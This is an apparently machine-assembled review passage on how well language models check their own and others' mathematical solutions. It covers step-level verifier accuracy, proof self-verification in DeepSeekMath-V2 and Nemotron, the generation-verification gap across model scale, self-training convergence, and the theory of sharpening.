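These two rates are not really comparable. A verifier that accepted every step would be right exactly as often as the generator, so it would tie on every problem without checking anything. To beat the generator, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. The table shows how easy that is, using the steps of all three generators. The third column of figures is calculated from the first two.

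| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | All steps judged correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% | 56% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 0% | 58% | 50% |

GPT-4.1 judges 63% of steps correctly, more than the 58% that the generators wrote correctly. But it misses six out of seven wrong steps, and its balanced accuracy is only slightly better than guessing.

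The verdicts on whole solutions are better evidence that checking works. GPT-5 accepted 36 of the 42 correct solutions and only 10 of the 158 flawed ones. Keeping only the solutions it accepted would raise the share of correct ones from 21% to 78%. Some of this success comes from easy cases. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the 200 solutions, got only 4 entirely right, and made the errors that every verifier found easiest to catch. Models also differed in how well they judged their own work, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models.

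A model can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. GPT-5 marked at least one step as wrong in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the published figures imply that it correctly identified the first error in only 107. This doesn't matter if the verdict only decides which solution to keep, but it could if the generator uses the criticism to revise its proof, as GPT-4 did when it revised graph colorings in response to conflicts it had invented.

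Weaker verifiers mostly erred by accepting gaps in the reasoning. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without noting the gap.

Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026 on the same solutions. The models' balanced accuracy for whole solutions ranged from 81.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with the 89.7% that Pandit and colleagues reported for GPT-5. These figures don't show a decline either, because the prompts differed and changing the verdict on one of the 42 correct solutions moves the score by more than a point.

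### Does learning to solve teach a model to check?

Pandit and colleagues noticed that the best verifiers were roughly the models best at solving hard problems. They suggest that a verifier may need a certain level of solving ability. But both skills could also improve together because the models are better in general.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues separated solving from checking by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in different ways. One copy learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its accuracy on validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but the share of 200 test proofs in which it judged every step correctly hardly changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%. Its scores fell slightly on four other checking benchmarks. Another copy, trained for the same number of updates on labeled proofs, improved to 74.7% on the test proofs. Practice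 at solving problems did not improve checking here, though practice at writing full proofs might have worked better than practice at final answers.

The labels came from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Claude models wrote each step in both ordinary mathematical prose and Lean, and the result in Lean became the label for the prose. Lean is a sound verifier of formal proofs, but as with plans, the difficulty moves to the translation, and Lean can reject a step whose mathematics is fine because of how the model formalized it. In an early audit, Claude Opus 5 found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labeled wrong. The researchers then dropped the kinds of failure that most often came from the formalization, though some mislabeled steps remain.

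Judging proofs more accurately did not help much with selecting correct ones. On problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the verifier trained on labeled proofs reached a balanced accuracy of 66.4%. When it chose among 16 proofs for the same problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Part of the balanced accuracy probably came from recognizing which problems were hard, which doesn't help a verifier choose between proofs for the same problem.

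### Choosing among final answers

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number, and the quickest way to check a number by itself is often to solve the problem again. In Jain's study, described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini chose among its own eight attempts at each of 86 AIME problems. This raised its accuracy by an estimated 7 points, only 36% of what perfect selection would have added.

The other model in the study, Gemini-3.5-flash, achieved 43% of its possible improvement. Jain reports that the stronger generator fell further short of its coverage in absolute terms and concludes that the shortfall widens with capability, but two models are too few to establish that trend. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points when a stronger model from the other family selected the answers and fell by 2.3 points when a weaker one did. On 86 problems, those changes amount to three and two problems, which could easily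 be chance. Even the 7 points gained from self-checking come to only about six problems. This is a workshop paper by a single author, and the result needs to be repeated on a larger set.

### Training a model to judge its own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to create a gap between checking proofs and writing them that ordinary training had not produced. Models trained only to reach correct final answers often judged flawed proofs valid. When Shao and colleagues had their proof generator write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors.

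The researchers built the verifier first. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verifier for matching these scores. But the verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so the researchers trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. Adding this judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

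The generator then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of own score) · (quality of own assessment)

where the accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score and the verifier's. A fatally flawed proof earns nothing if the generator claims it is perfect, but up to 0.24 if the generator admits the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Admitting an error therefore pays better than hiding it, and fixing the error pays best.

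For the hardest problems, the trained generator did all the work itself. It wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best proofs in light of the criticisms. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results:

- On the 2025 IMO, it solved five of six problems.
- On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another.
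- On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90.

According to Shao and colleagues, the fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real errors in its own work. This is much stronger evidence of self-verification than GPT-4's verdicts on graph colorings, though the contest scores don't show how much the checking helped beyond making many attempts. Shao and colleagues also report that the proofs the model rated highest were better than its average proof, but they used their own verifier to grade them. Since the generator started from a copy of the verifier, the two may miss the same errors.

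Checking takes a lot of compute in this system. The first round alone has 64 proofs and 4,096 checks, 64 for each proof. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the same loop with a smaller model, which made 128 attempts at a proof and again checked each one 64 times.

### Why require every check to pass?

Checking a proof repeatedly can catch a subtle gap, but only with a suitable rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose a verifier notices the gap in 20% of readings, and the readings are independent. With 16 readings, a majority vote will almost always accept the proof. If one objection is enough to reject it, the proof is accepted only 2.8% of the time (0.8¹⁶).

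The strict rule also increases false alarms, as it did for Sudoku. If the verifier objects to a correct proof in 5% of readings, the proof passes all 16 readings only 44% of the time, and all 64 readings only 4% of the time. When Shao and colleagues used repeated checks to label new training data, they counted an objection only if most of several meta-checks confirmed it.

Pandit and colleagues found that majority voting over as many as 16 quick checks by the open model gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful improvement, but letting the model reason longer in one check did help. Even when the votes are independent, the majority will usually miss a gap that the verifier misses most of the time.

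Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured how strictness affects checking on a set of 300 proofs. Three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra checked each proof eight times: the general release, one fine-tuned on examples of proofs and checks, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are correct |
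|---|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 83% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 92% |
| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 62% |
| Both trained versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 65% |

Accepting proofs that fail up to two of 16 checks lets in 15 times as many wrong proofs as requiring them to pass all 16. The strict rule rejects four out of five correct proofs, but this mostly slows the search, since a rejected proof can still be revised or become the final submission, whereas accepting a wrong proof ends the search. The set contained unusually many difficult proofs that had scored well, so error rates on a more typical set would differ.

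In separate runs, each version wrote, checked and revised its own proofs for 30 problems. It accepted a proof only if there were at least 60 valid checks and all of them gave full marks. The fine-tuned version accepted proofs of 21 problems, and each proof earned the full 7 points. The other two versions accepted proofs of 23 problems each and earned 145 and 152 of a possible 161 points. A model's acceptance of its own proof can therefore be quite trustworthy if the rule for accepting it is strict enough.

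But the graders in these experiments were also language models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For the 2026 IMO, Moshkov and colleagues entered a system that combined the three versions, and official human graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own checks and the three outside models had both estimated about 32 points, and the whole difference came from those two problems. The strict rule was more accurate than these average scores, because the system's checks unanimously accepted only the four proofs that earned full marks.

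Even unanimous checks can miss an error. One of the 300 proofs claimed an optimum that an explicit counterexample refutes, yet all three versions of Nemotron gave it full marks in all eight of their checks.

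## Does the gap grow with pretraining compute?

The models that checked olympiad proofs well had special training in checking. Base models get no such training, but they might learn to check during pretraining, and get better at it with more pretraining. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing base models that differ in pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to pretrain a model, which is often estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They found no clear trend in the generation–verification gap itself, but the relative gap, which divides each problem's gain by the room left for improvement, grows with compute.

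### Seven families of base models

The study covers the Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5 families. The problems came from GSM8K (1,320 questions) and MATH (5,000 harder competition problems). As before, each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once.

The table shows GSM8K results for three model families, using written scores from 1 to 10 and a cut-off of 8. The last column, calculated from the accuracy and the gap, is the factor by which filtering multiplied the odds of a correct answer.

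| Base model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% | 1.00 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% | 1.04 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% | 1.09 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% | 1.08 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% | 1.08 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% | 1.09 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% | 1.14 |
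| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.64 | 1.6% | 1.03 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.78 | 10.0% | 1.12 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 1.97 | 13.7% | 1.12 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.08 | 14.3% | 1.16 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.02 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 0.97 | 1.8% | 1.06 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.44 | 12.2% | 1.15 |

Song and colleagues say the relative gap rises monotonically, but it is smaller for Qwen-1.5 7B than for the 4B model. When the models wrote "correct" or "incorrect" instead of a score, the 7B model fitted the trend but the 14B model did not. These dips may be noise. The trend also appeared when Song and colleagues made the sampling more random or less random, apart from one more dip at 14B.

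The gaps on MATH appear only in graphs. With written verdicts, the relative gap again rises with compute in the Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-2 families, but the plain gap again shows no clear trend.

They conjecture that the relative gap is a linear function of the logarithm of compute C:

relative gap ≈ a + b · ln C

Each family has its own a and b, and these differ a lot between families. Yi-1.5 9B, for example, has a relative gap of 14.3%, higher than that of Llama-2 70B. The straight line is only a rough fit. Meta trained all three Llama-2 models on about two trillion tokens, so their compute is proportional to their size. On a straight line, the step from 13B to 70B should raise the relative gap between two and three times as much as the step from 7B to 13B, but the actual increase was about seven times as large. Three models are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

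### How much of the trend is arithmetic?

A model's relative gap can rise even if its checking doesn't improve. Suppose three generators of different strength all use a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones.

| Generator accuracy | After filtering | Gain (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.3% | 7.3 | 9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 20% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 | 29% |

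The verifier is equally good in all three rows, but the relative gap triples. The gain rises and then falls, which looks like no trend at all. If p is the generator's accuracy and L is the factor on the odds (here 0.9/0.6 = 1.5), then

relative gap = p(L − 1) / (1 + p(L − 1))

For any L above 1, this grows with p. When nearly all answers are correct, a filter that removes wrong answers more often than correct ones cuts the error rate almost in proportion. When nearly all are wrong, the answers that pass are still nearly all wrong, so the error rate hardly changes.

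Qwen-2 shows the same pattern from 1.5B to 7B. The factor on the odds stays at 1.12, the gain falls from 2.78 to 1.97 points, and the relative gap rises from 10.0% to 13.7%. These averages give no evidence that the 7B model is better at judging its own answers.

But checking does seem to improve over the full range of sizes. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the average gain divided by the average error rate rises from 4.3% at 4B to 9.7% at 72B. (The published relative gaps are higher because they average over problems.) If the 72B model had the 4B model's factor of 1.09, its higher accuracy alone would bring the figure to 6.3%. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for about a third of the rise, and a better factor accounts for the rest. The factor improves almost entirely between 32B and 72B.

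The factor also varies little among the largest models, from 1.14 to 1.16 for all five models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, including Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, even though their accuracies range from 48% to 82%. In every family, the factor is higher for the largest model than for the smallest. This is better evidence that self-checking improves with scale than the relative gap is. The factor is still a rough measure, because problems that a model always or never solves contribute nothing to the gain, and the share of such problems probably changes with model size.

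### Changing only the verifier or only the generator

When a model that checks its own answers gets larger, the verifier and the generator both improve. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by having each model in a family check the answers of all the others. The table gives the gap in points for Qwen-2 with written scores.

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
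|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

The gain rises with the size of the verifier (along a row) and mostly falls as the generator gets larger (down a column). When a model checks its own answers, verifier and generator grow together (along the diagonal), so the two effects roughly cancel and the plain gap shows no trend. The results for Llama-2 and for one-word verdicts are similar, though with more exceptions than Song and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Llama-2 70B gained slightly more on the 13B model's answers than on the 7B model's.

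The top row is the clearest evidence that checking improves with pretraining compute. The answers being checked are the same across the row, so neither the arithmetic of the relative gap nor a change in the generator can explain the rise from 0.64 to 21.60 points. Some of the rise may come from spotting unfinished answers.

The last column also helps address the earlier problem that gains shrink for a very accurate generator even if its errors are just as easy to spot. The 72B verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.6 for the 0.5B generator, 1.9 for the 1.5B, 1.4 for the 7B and 1.2 for itself. This factor would stay the same if gains shrank only because the generator was more accurate.

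A large verifier is most useful with a generator that isn't much weaker. With the 72B model checking, the 0.5B model's accuracy rises to 48%, but the 72B model answers 82% of the problems correctly without any checking. The 7B model also reaches 82% with the same verifier. The 72B model still has to check every answer, so this may save little compute.

### Are strong models' errors harder to detect?

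A strong generator tends to fail on hard problems, so its errors might be harder to detect only because the problems are harder. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effect of generator strength from that of problem difficulty. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning before judging each answer correct or incorrect.

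To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and took one wrong answer from each. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The problems were the same and the rates don't depend on the generator's accuracy, so the stronger model's errors were harder for this verifier to detect. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Faulty reference answers could complicate the comparison, because they cause correct solutions to be counted as errors, and such cases would make up a larger share of a strong model's few errors.

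One problem shows how the kind of error can affect whether a verifier catches it. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but added all of them, including the odd sums, and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o omitted the case in which both people pick 2, but every later step was consistent with that mistake. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama-3.1-8B's.

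Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average accuracy of all the generators. Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but how many wrong answers they rejected did not change consistently with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, GPT-4o rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5.

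A verifier that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than chance. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer. If it picks either wrong option equally often, it also accepts half of the wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason verifiers fell below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems.

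Models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers, but the strength of this relationship depended on problem difficulty. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, which generators solved 40–50% of the time, the correlation between solving ability and balanced verification accuracy was above 0.9. On hard problems, which generators solved 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 65% however good the verifier was at solving problems.

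A stronger verifier sometimes adds little. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o had its largest advantage on problems of medium difficulty with weak or medium generators. With Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, the two verifiers produced similar gains, which peaked at only about 10 points. Their gains were also similar on very easy and very hard problems. Checking helps little in most of these cases, so the similar gains are a reason not to use a strong verifier there, but they don't show that the weak one works well.

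Verification helped weak to medium generators most, as in the cross-checks with Qwen-2. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. This fits the finding that a verifier helps strong generators less. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure pretraining compute, and all their models had further training after pretraining, so their study doesn't test the logarithmic trend.

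### One-word verdicts and written verdicts

Song and colleagues found the trend only with some forms of verdict. With one-word verdicts, keeping the top fifth of answers to each GSM8K problem raised the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 7B by 7.4 points. The same method lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for the 14B model and 2.0 points for the 32B model, but raised it by 4.8 points for the 72B model. Tournament results were also erratic, with a relative gap of 15.0% for Llama-3.1 8B and −1.0% for the 70B version.

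Written scores gave positive gaps for all the medium and large models, but one-word verdicts often gave larger ones. For Llama-3.1 70B, the gap was 6.8 points with one-word verdicts and 2.7 with written scores. This may be partly because the two methods remove different numbers of answers. Every model gave its own answers a 10 more often than any other score, so a cut-off of 8 on the written scores probably removes few answers and can't change accuracy much. Keeping only the top fifth of answers, as the one-word method does, can raise or lower accuracy a lot.

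The conjecture about compute is harder to test because Song and colleagues state it for forms of verdict that produce the trend, which is partly circular. A fairer test would choose the form of verdict first and then measure new models.

Song and colleagues also conclude that small models can't improve themselves, naming Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. With written verdicts, none of the three gained as much as one point. But with one-word verdicts and only the top fifth of answers kept, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points and Llama-2 7B gained 2.2. Both models seem to have some information about which answers are right but to be unable to use it in a written check. They suggest that self-improvement requires a minimum level of reasoning and instruction-following ability, which would explain why the written checks failed.

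Combining forms of verdict usually helps. Song and colleagues combined them by keeping only the answers that passed every filter. For Qwen-2 1.5B, filtering by one-word verdicts gained 5.3 points, by written scores 2.8, and by both 7.7. For Qwen-2 72B, no single form gained more than 2.5 points, but all three non-tournament forms together gained 3.7. The forms probably make different mistakes, since their verdicts on the same answers agreed only weakly (the correlations for Qwen-1.5 7B were between 0.18 and 0.39). Part of the benefit may also come from the stricter filter. For Llama-3.1 8B, however, all three forms together gained 3.0 points, less than the 4.3 from one-word verdicts alone.

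### Where the trend may not hold

The trend is much less reliable after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Song and colleagues found no trend for Qwen-1.5-Chat on GSM8K or Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH. They found one for Llama-2-Chat, but from only three models. Post-training may already have closed some of the gap, because developers sometimes train a model on its own filtered answers.

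An experiment with Qwen-1.5 shows how this can happen. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the GSM8K answers that the models had accepted. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size, so larger models could not keep improving for longer. For the 7B model, coverage with many samples also fell. Coverage did not fall when Song and colleagues filtered the model's answers with the true labels instead, which suggests that the model had been learning wrong answers it had accepted.

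The trend also doesn't hold for every task. On trivia, the gap stayed near zero at every size, and on Sudoku, substantial gains appeared only in some of the largest models. Davidson and colleagues found that the gap between recognizing and recalling an individual fact opens and then closes as training continues, so there is no reason to expect steady growth, though their study doesn't retest the trend with compute. Even in school mathematics, testing the trend in stronger models would require harder problems, because a model that solves nearly all of GSM8K makes too few errors for a reliable measurement of the relative gap.

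The conjecture also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. Song and colleagues collected only one short verdict per answer. When they instead collected 64 verdicts on the same answer, the larger Qwen-1.5 models usually gave the same one every time, so repeating the verdict would probably have added little for larger models.

Longer reasoning can improve verification more than using a larger model does. Pandit and colleagues scored verifiers on individual steps of olympiad-level solutions, combining how well they accepted correct steps and rejected wrong ones. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20B scored 59.7 and the larger gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5, a difference of less than 2 points. With more reasoning, their scores rose to 70.9 and 74.6.

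## Why do reasoning models gain so little from checking themselves?

Reasoning models solve far more problems than base models and are better at spotting other models' mistakes, but filtering their own answers barely raises their accuracy. Lu and colleagues found this by comparing 37 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Six of the families are the base and post-trained versions of Llama3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The seventh, DeepSeek, contains smaller Qwen models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

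### Verification within and across families

Each of the 21 post-trained models judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Averaged over nine tasks, verifier gain (precision minus the solver's accuracy) was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. The best solvers were also the most accurate judges overall, but they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families.

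Lu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. The post-trained models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones. They gained less from checking their own answers and more from checking those of other model families, with a larger increase for Qwen3.

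Reasoning models gain less from self-verification partly because they have fewer wrong answers to filter out. Suppose a base model answers 45% of problems correctly, and accepts 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 14.6 points. If post-training raises the model's initial accuracy to 80% without changing the acceptance rates, the gain falls to 7.8 points. If the model also starts accepting 70% of its wrong answers, the gain falls to 3.7 points. In this example, more than half of the drop comes from the higher initial accuracy.

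A similar problem affects the comparison between families. When a strong model checks itself, all the answers come from a strong solver, but many of the answers it checks from other families come from weak solvers, which make more errors and, as Zhou and colleagues found, errors that are easier to detect. A fairer test would have a solver and an equally capable model from another family both check the solver's answers, then compare their verdicts.

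Discarding outputs that lacked a final answer in the required box may also have lowered the measured gains. Reasoning models write at length, so they probably lost more of their attempts at hard problems, where there would have been the most errors to catch.

### Does this contradict the trend with pretraining compute?

In Lu and colleagues' study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained less from self-verification than the older model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama3. This seems to conflict with an earlier finding that the relative gap grows with pretraining compute in base models, which suggests that the strongest models should gain most from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the earlier study also used older model families.

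The two studies conflict less than this suggests. The plain generation–verification gap showed no clear trend with compute, and it is closer to verifier gain than the relative gap is. Lu and colleagues also average over several sets of knowledge questions, where self-checking adds almost nothing at any model size. Both studies found that stronger models are better at checking other models' answers, but it is unclear why this skill helps so little with their own.

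### Checks inside the answer

A reasoning model may already have checked its answer while producing it. To test this, Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families that gained almost nothing from a separate check.

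This could also explain why reasoning models accept more of their own errors. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 20 contain slips, and 20 rest on misunderstandings that the model can't recognize. When it checks them, it accepts all the correct answers, catches 18 of the slips, and misses every misunderstanding. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 60% to 73%, but the model still accepts 55% of its wrong answers.

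Now suppose the model makes the same check while answering and corrects those 18 slips. Its accuracy is then 78% before any separate check, and 20 of the 22 remaining errors are misunderstandings. A second check of the same quality raises accuracy only to 79%, and the model accepts 92% of its wrong answers. The gain is small because most of the easy errors are already corrected, not because the model's judgement is worse. The same check would still catch slips in the answers of a model that doesn't revise its work, which fits the larger gains across model families.

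Keywords are a crude measure of checking. A single match anywhere in an output counts as checking, so longer outputs are more likely to qualify, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" can appear for other reasons. A match also doesn't show that the model tested anything relevant or corrected an error. The comparison involves only four model families, which differ in many other ways. Comparing a single model with its reasoning switched on and off would be a better test.

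This explanation doesn't fit Qwen2.5 well, because post-training also reduced its gain from self-verification even though the post-trained models almost never used the checking phrases. Higher accuracy may account for some of that drop, but it doesn't directly explain why the models accepted more of their own wrong answers. Checking while answering also doesn't make selection useless for all current models, since GPT-5.4-mini still gained an estimated 7 points on AIME by choosing among its own answers.

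### Errors that the solver and verifier share

A verifier is likely to accept a solver's mistake if it would make the same one. Lu and colleagues looked for this effect in the 12 small models on which they had tested verifier gain. These models formed 24 solver-verifier pairs within families and 108 across families. They used a text-embedding model to turn each solution into a vector, then measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were.

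In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear relationship. The results were much the same when the researchers measured similarity by the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, adjusted for how predictable that solver's text was in general.

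These results support using a verifier from another family, but they don't show why similar models miss each other's errors. Lu and colleagues describe a bias toward solutions that resemble the verifier's own reasoning. The models may also lack the same knowledge or misread the same questions. Rewriting wrong solutions in another model's style would help separate these causes. The verifier should then reject more of them if it is biased toward its own style, but not if it shares the misunderstanding.

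The models' accuracy could also explain some of the correlation. Two strong models write similar solutions partly because both are often right, and their remaining errors are mostly on hard problems. The analysis also leaves out self-verification, which supplies only one data point per model, so applying the result to a model that checks itself extrapolates beyond the pairs tested.

### What happens when a model trains on answers it accepts?

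Training can also use up the information in a model's verdicts. The clearest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had accepted. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds with written verdicts, and after one round with one-word verdicts on the 7B model. They saw the same leveling off on MATH.

The first round of self-training raised the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models by more than filtering could explain. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models learning to present their answers in the required format. An improvement after self-training therefore doesn't, by itself, show how much the verdicts contributed.

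A simple calculation shows why the gap should close. Let q(y) be the probability that the verifier accepts answer y. If training reproduces the filtered answers exactly and q stays the same, then after n rounds

πₙ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · q(y)ⁿ

If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the first round removes every rejected answer and the second has nothing left to remove. If the verdicts vary, each round shifts the model further toward the answers the verifier accepts most often, whether or not they are right.

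For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time, and another 20% of the time. It accepts the correct answer with probability 0.8 and the wrong ones with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. After one round, its accuracy rises to 32%, because the second wrong answer loses most of its share. After ten rounds, accuracy has fallen to 16% and the model gives the first wrong answer 84% of the time.

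This kind of convergence could explain why the 7B model lost coverage with many samples, even though pass@k rose for small k. Verifying with the true labels prevented the loss, but verifying with the 72B model did not.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a theory of how training can move into the generator what a model could already recognize. They start from a self-reward r, which is any score that the model can give its own answers without outside help, such as a verdict or a log-probability. Sharpening is training that makes the model produce the answer with the highest self-reward:

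π̂(x) ≈ arg max r(y | x), over all answers y

Once a model is sharpened, almost every sample is already the answer the model scores highest, so using that score to choose among several samples adds almost nothing.

The proofs use the base model's log-probability, ln π(y | x), as the self-reward. A model can easily compute this for a given answer, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case. Greedy decoding can miss it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each full answer has probability 0.06. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that full answer has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it starts with A.

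How many samples sharpening needs depends on how rare the most probable answer, y*, is. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*(x) | x)

This differs from coverage in the sense of pass@k, because y* doesn't have to be correct. One method they analyze draws several answers per prompt, keeps the most probable one, and trains on it. The total number of samples it needs is at most of the order

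C · ln(|Π| / ρ) · ln(1/δ) / (δ · ε²)

Here Π is the set of models that training can choose from, and ρ is the probability that the method fails. When it succeeds, the new model gives y* with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. If y* has a probability of 1 in 100 on every prompt, C is 100. If y* is a hundred times less likely, the bound is a hundred times larger.

The bound assumes that some model in Π exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected answers. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns about the base model only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that explores unlikely answers can avoid this dependence, but the proof needs further assumptions, including a clear margin between the best and second-best answers.

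The proofs don't guarantee that the sharpened model is more accurate, because they also hold when the most probable answer is wrong. The evidence that probability is a useful self-reward comes from experiments, in which correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones for every combination of model and task tested. But choosing the most probable of several samples sometimes lowered accuracy, partly because it favored short answers that left out the reasoning.

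Huang and colleagues then trained two models on the most probable of 50 answers to each prompt. Compared with greedy decoding before training, accuracy on MATH rose by 19% in relative terms for Phi-3.5-Mini and by 9% for Mistral-7B, though the second figure has a large margin of error. Phi-3.5-Mini also gained 12% on a set of logic questions but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each training run, so they are probably somewhat high. Both models had already been through post-training, so a self-reward can sometimes add gains that ordinary post-training leaves out.

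### How fast does the gap close?

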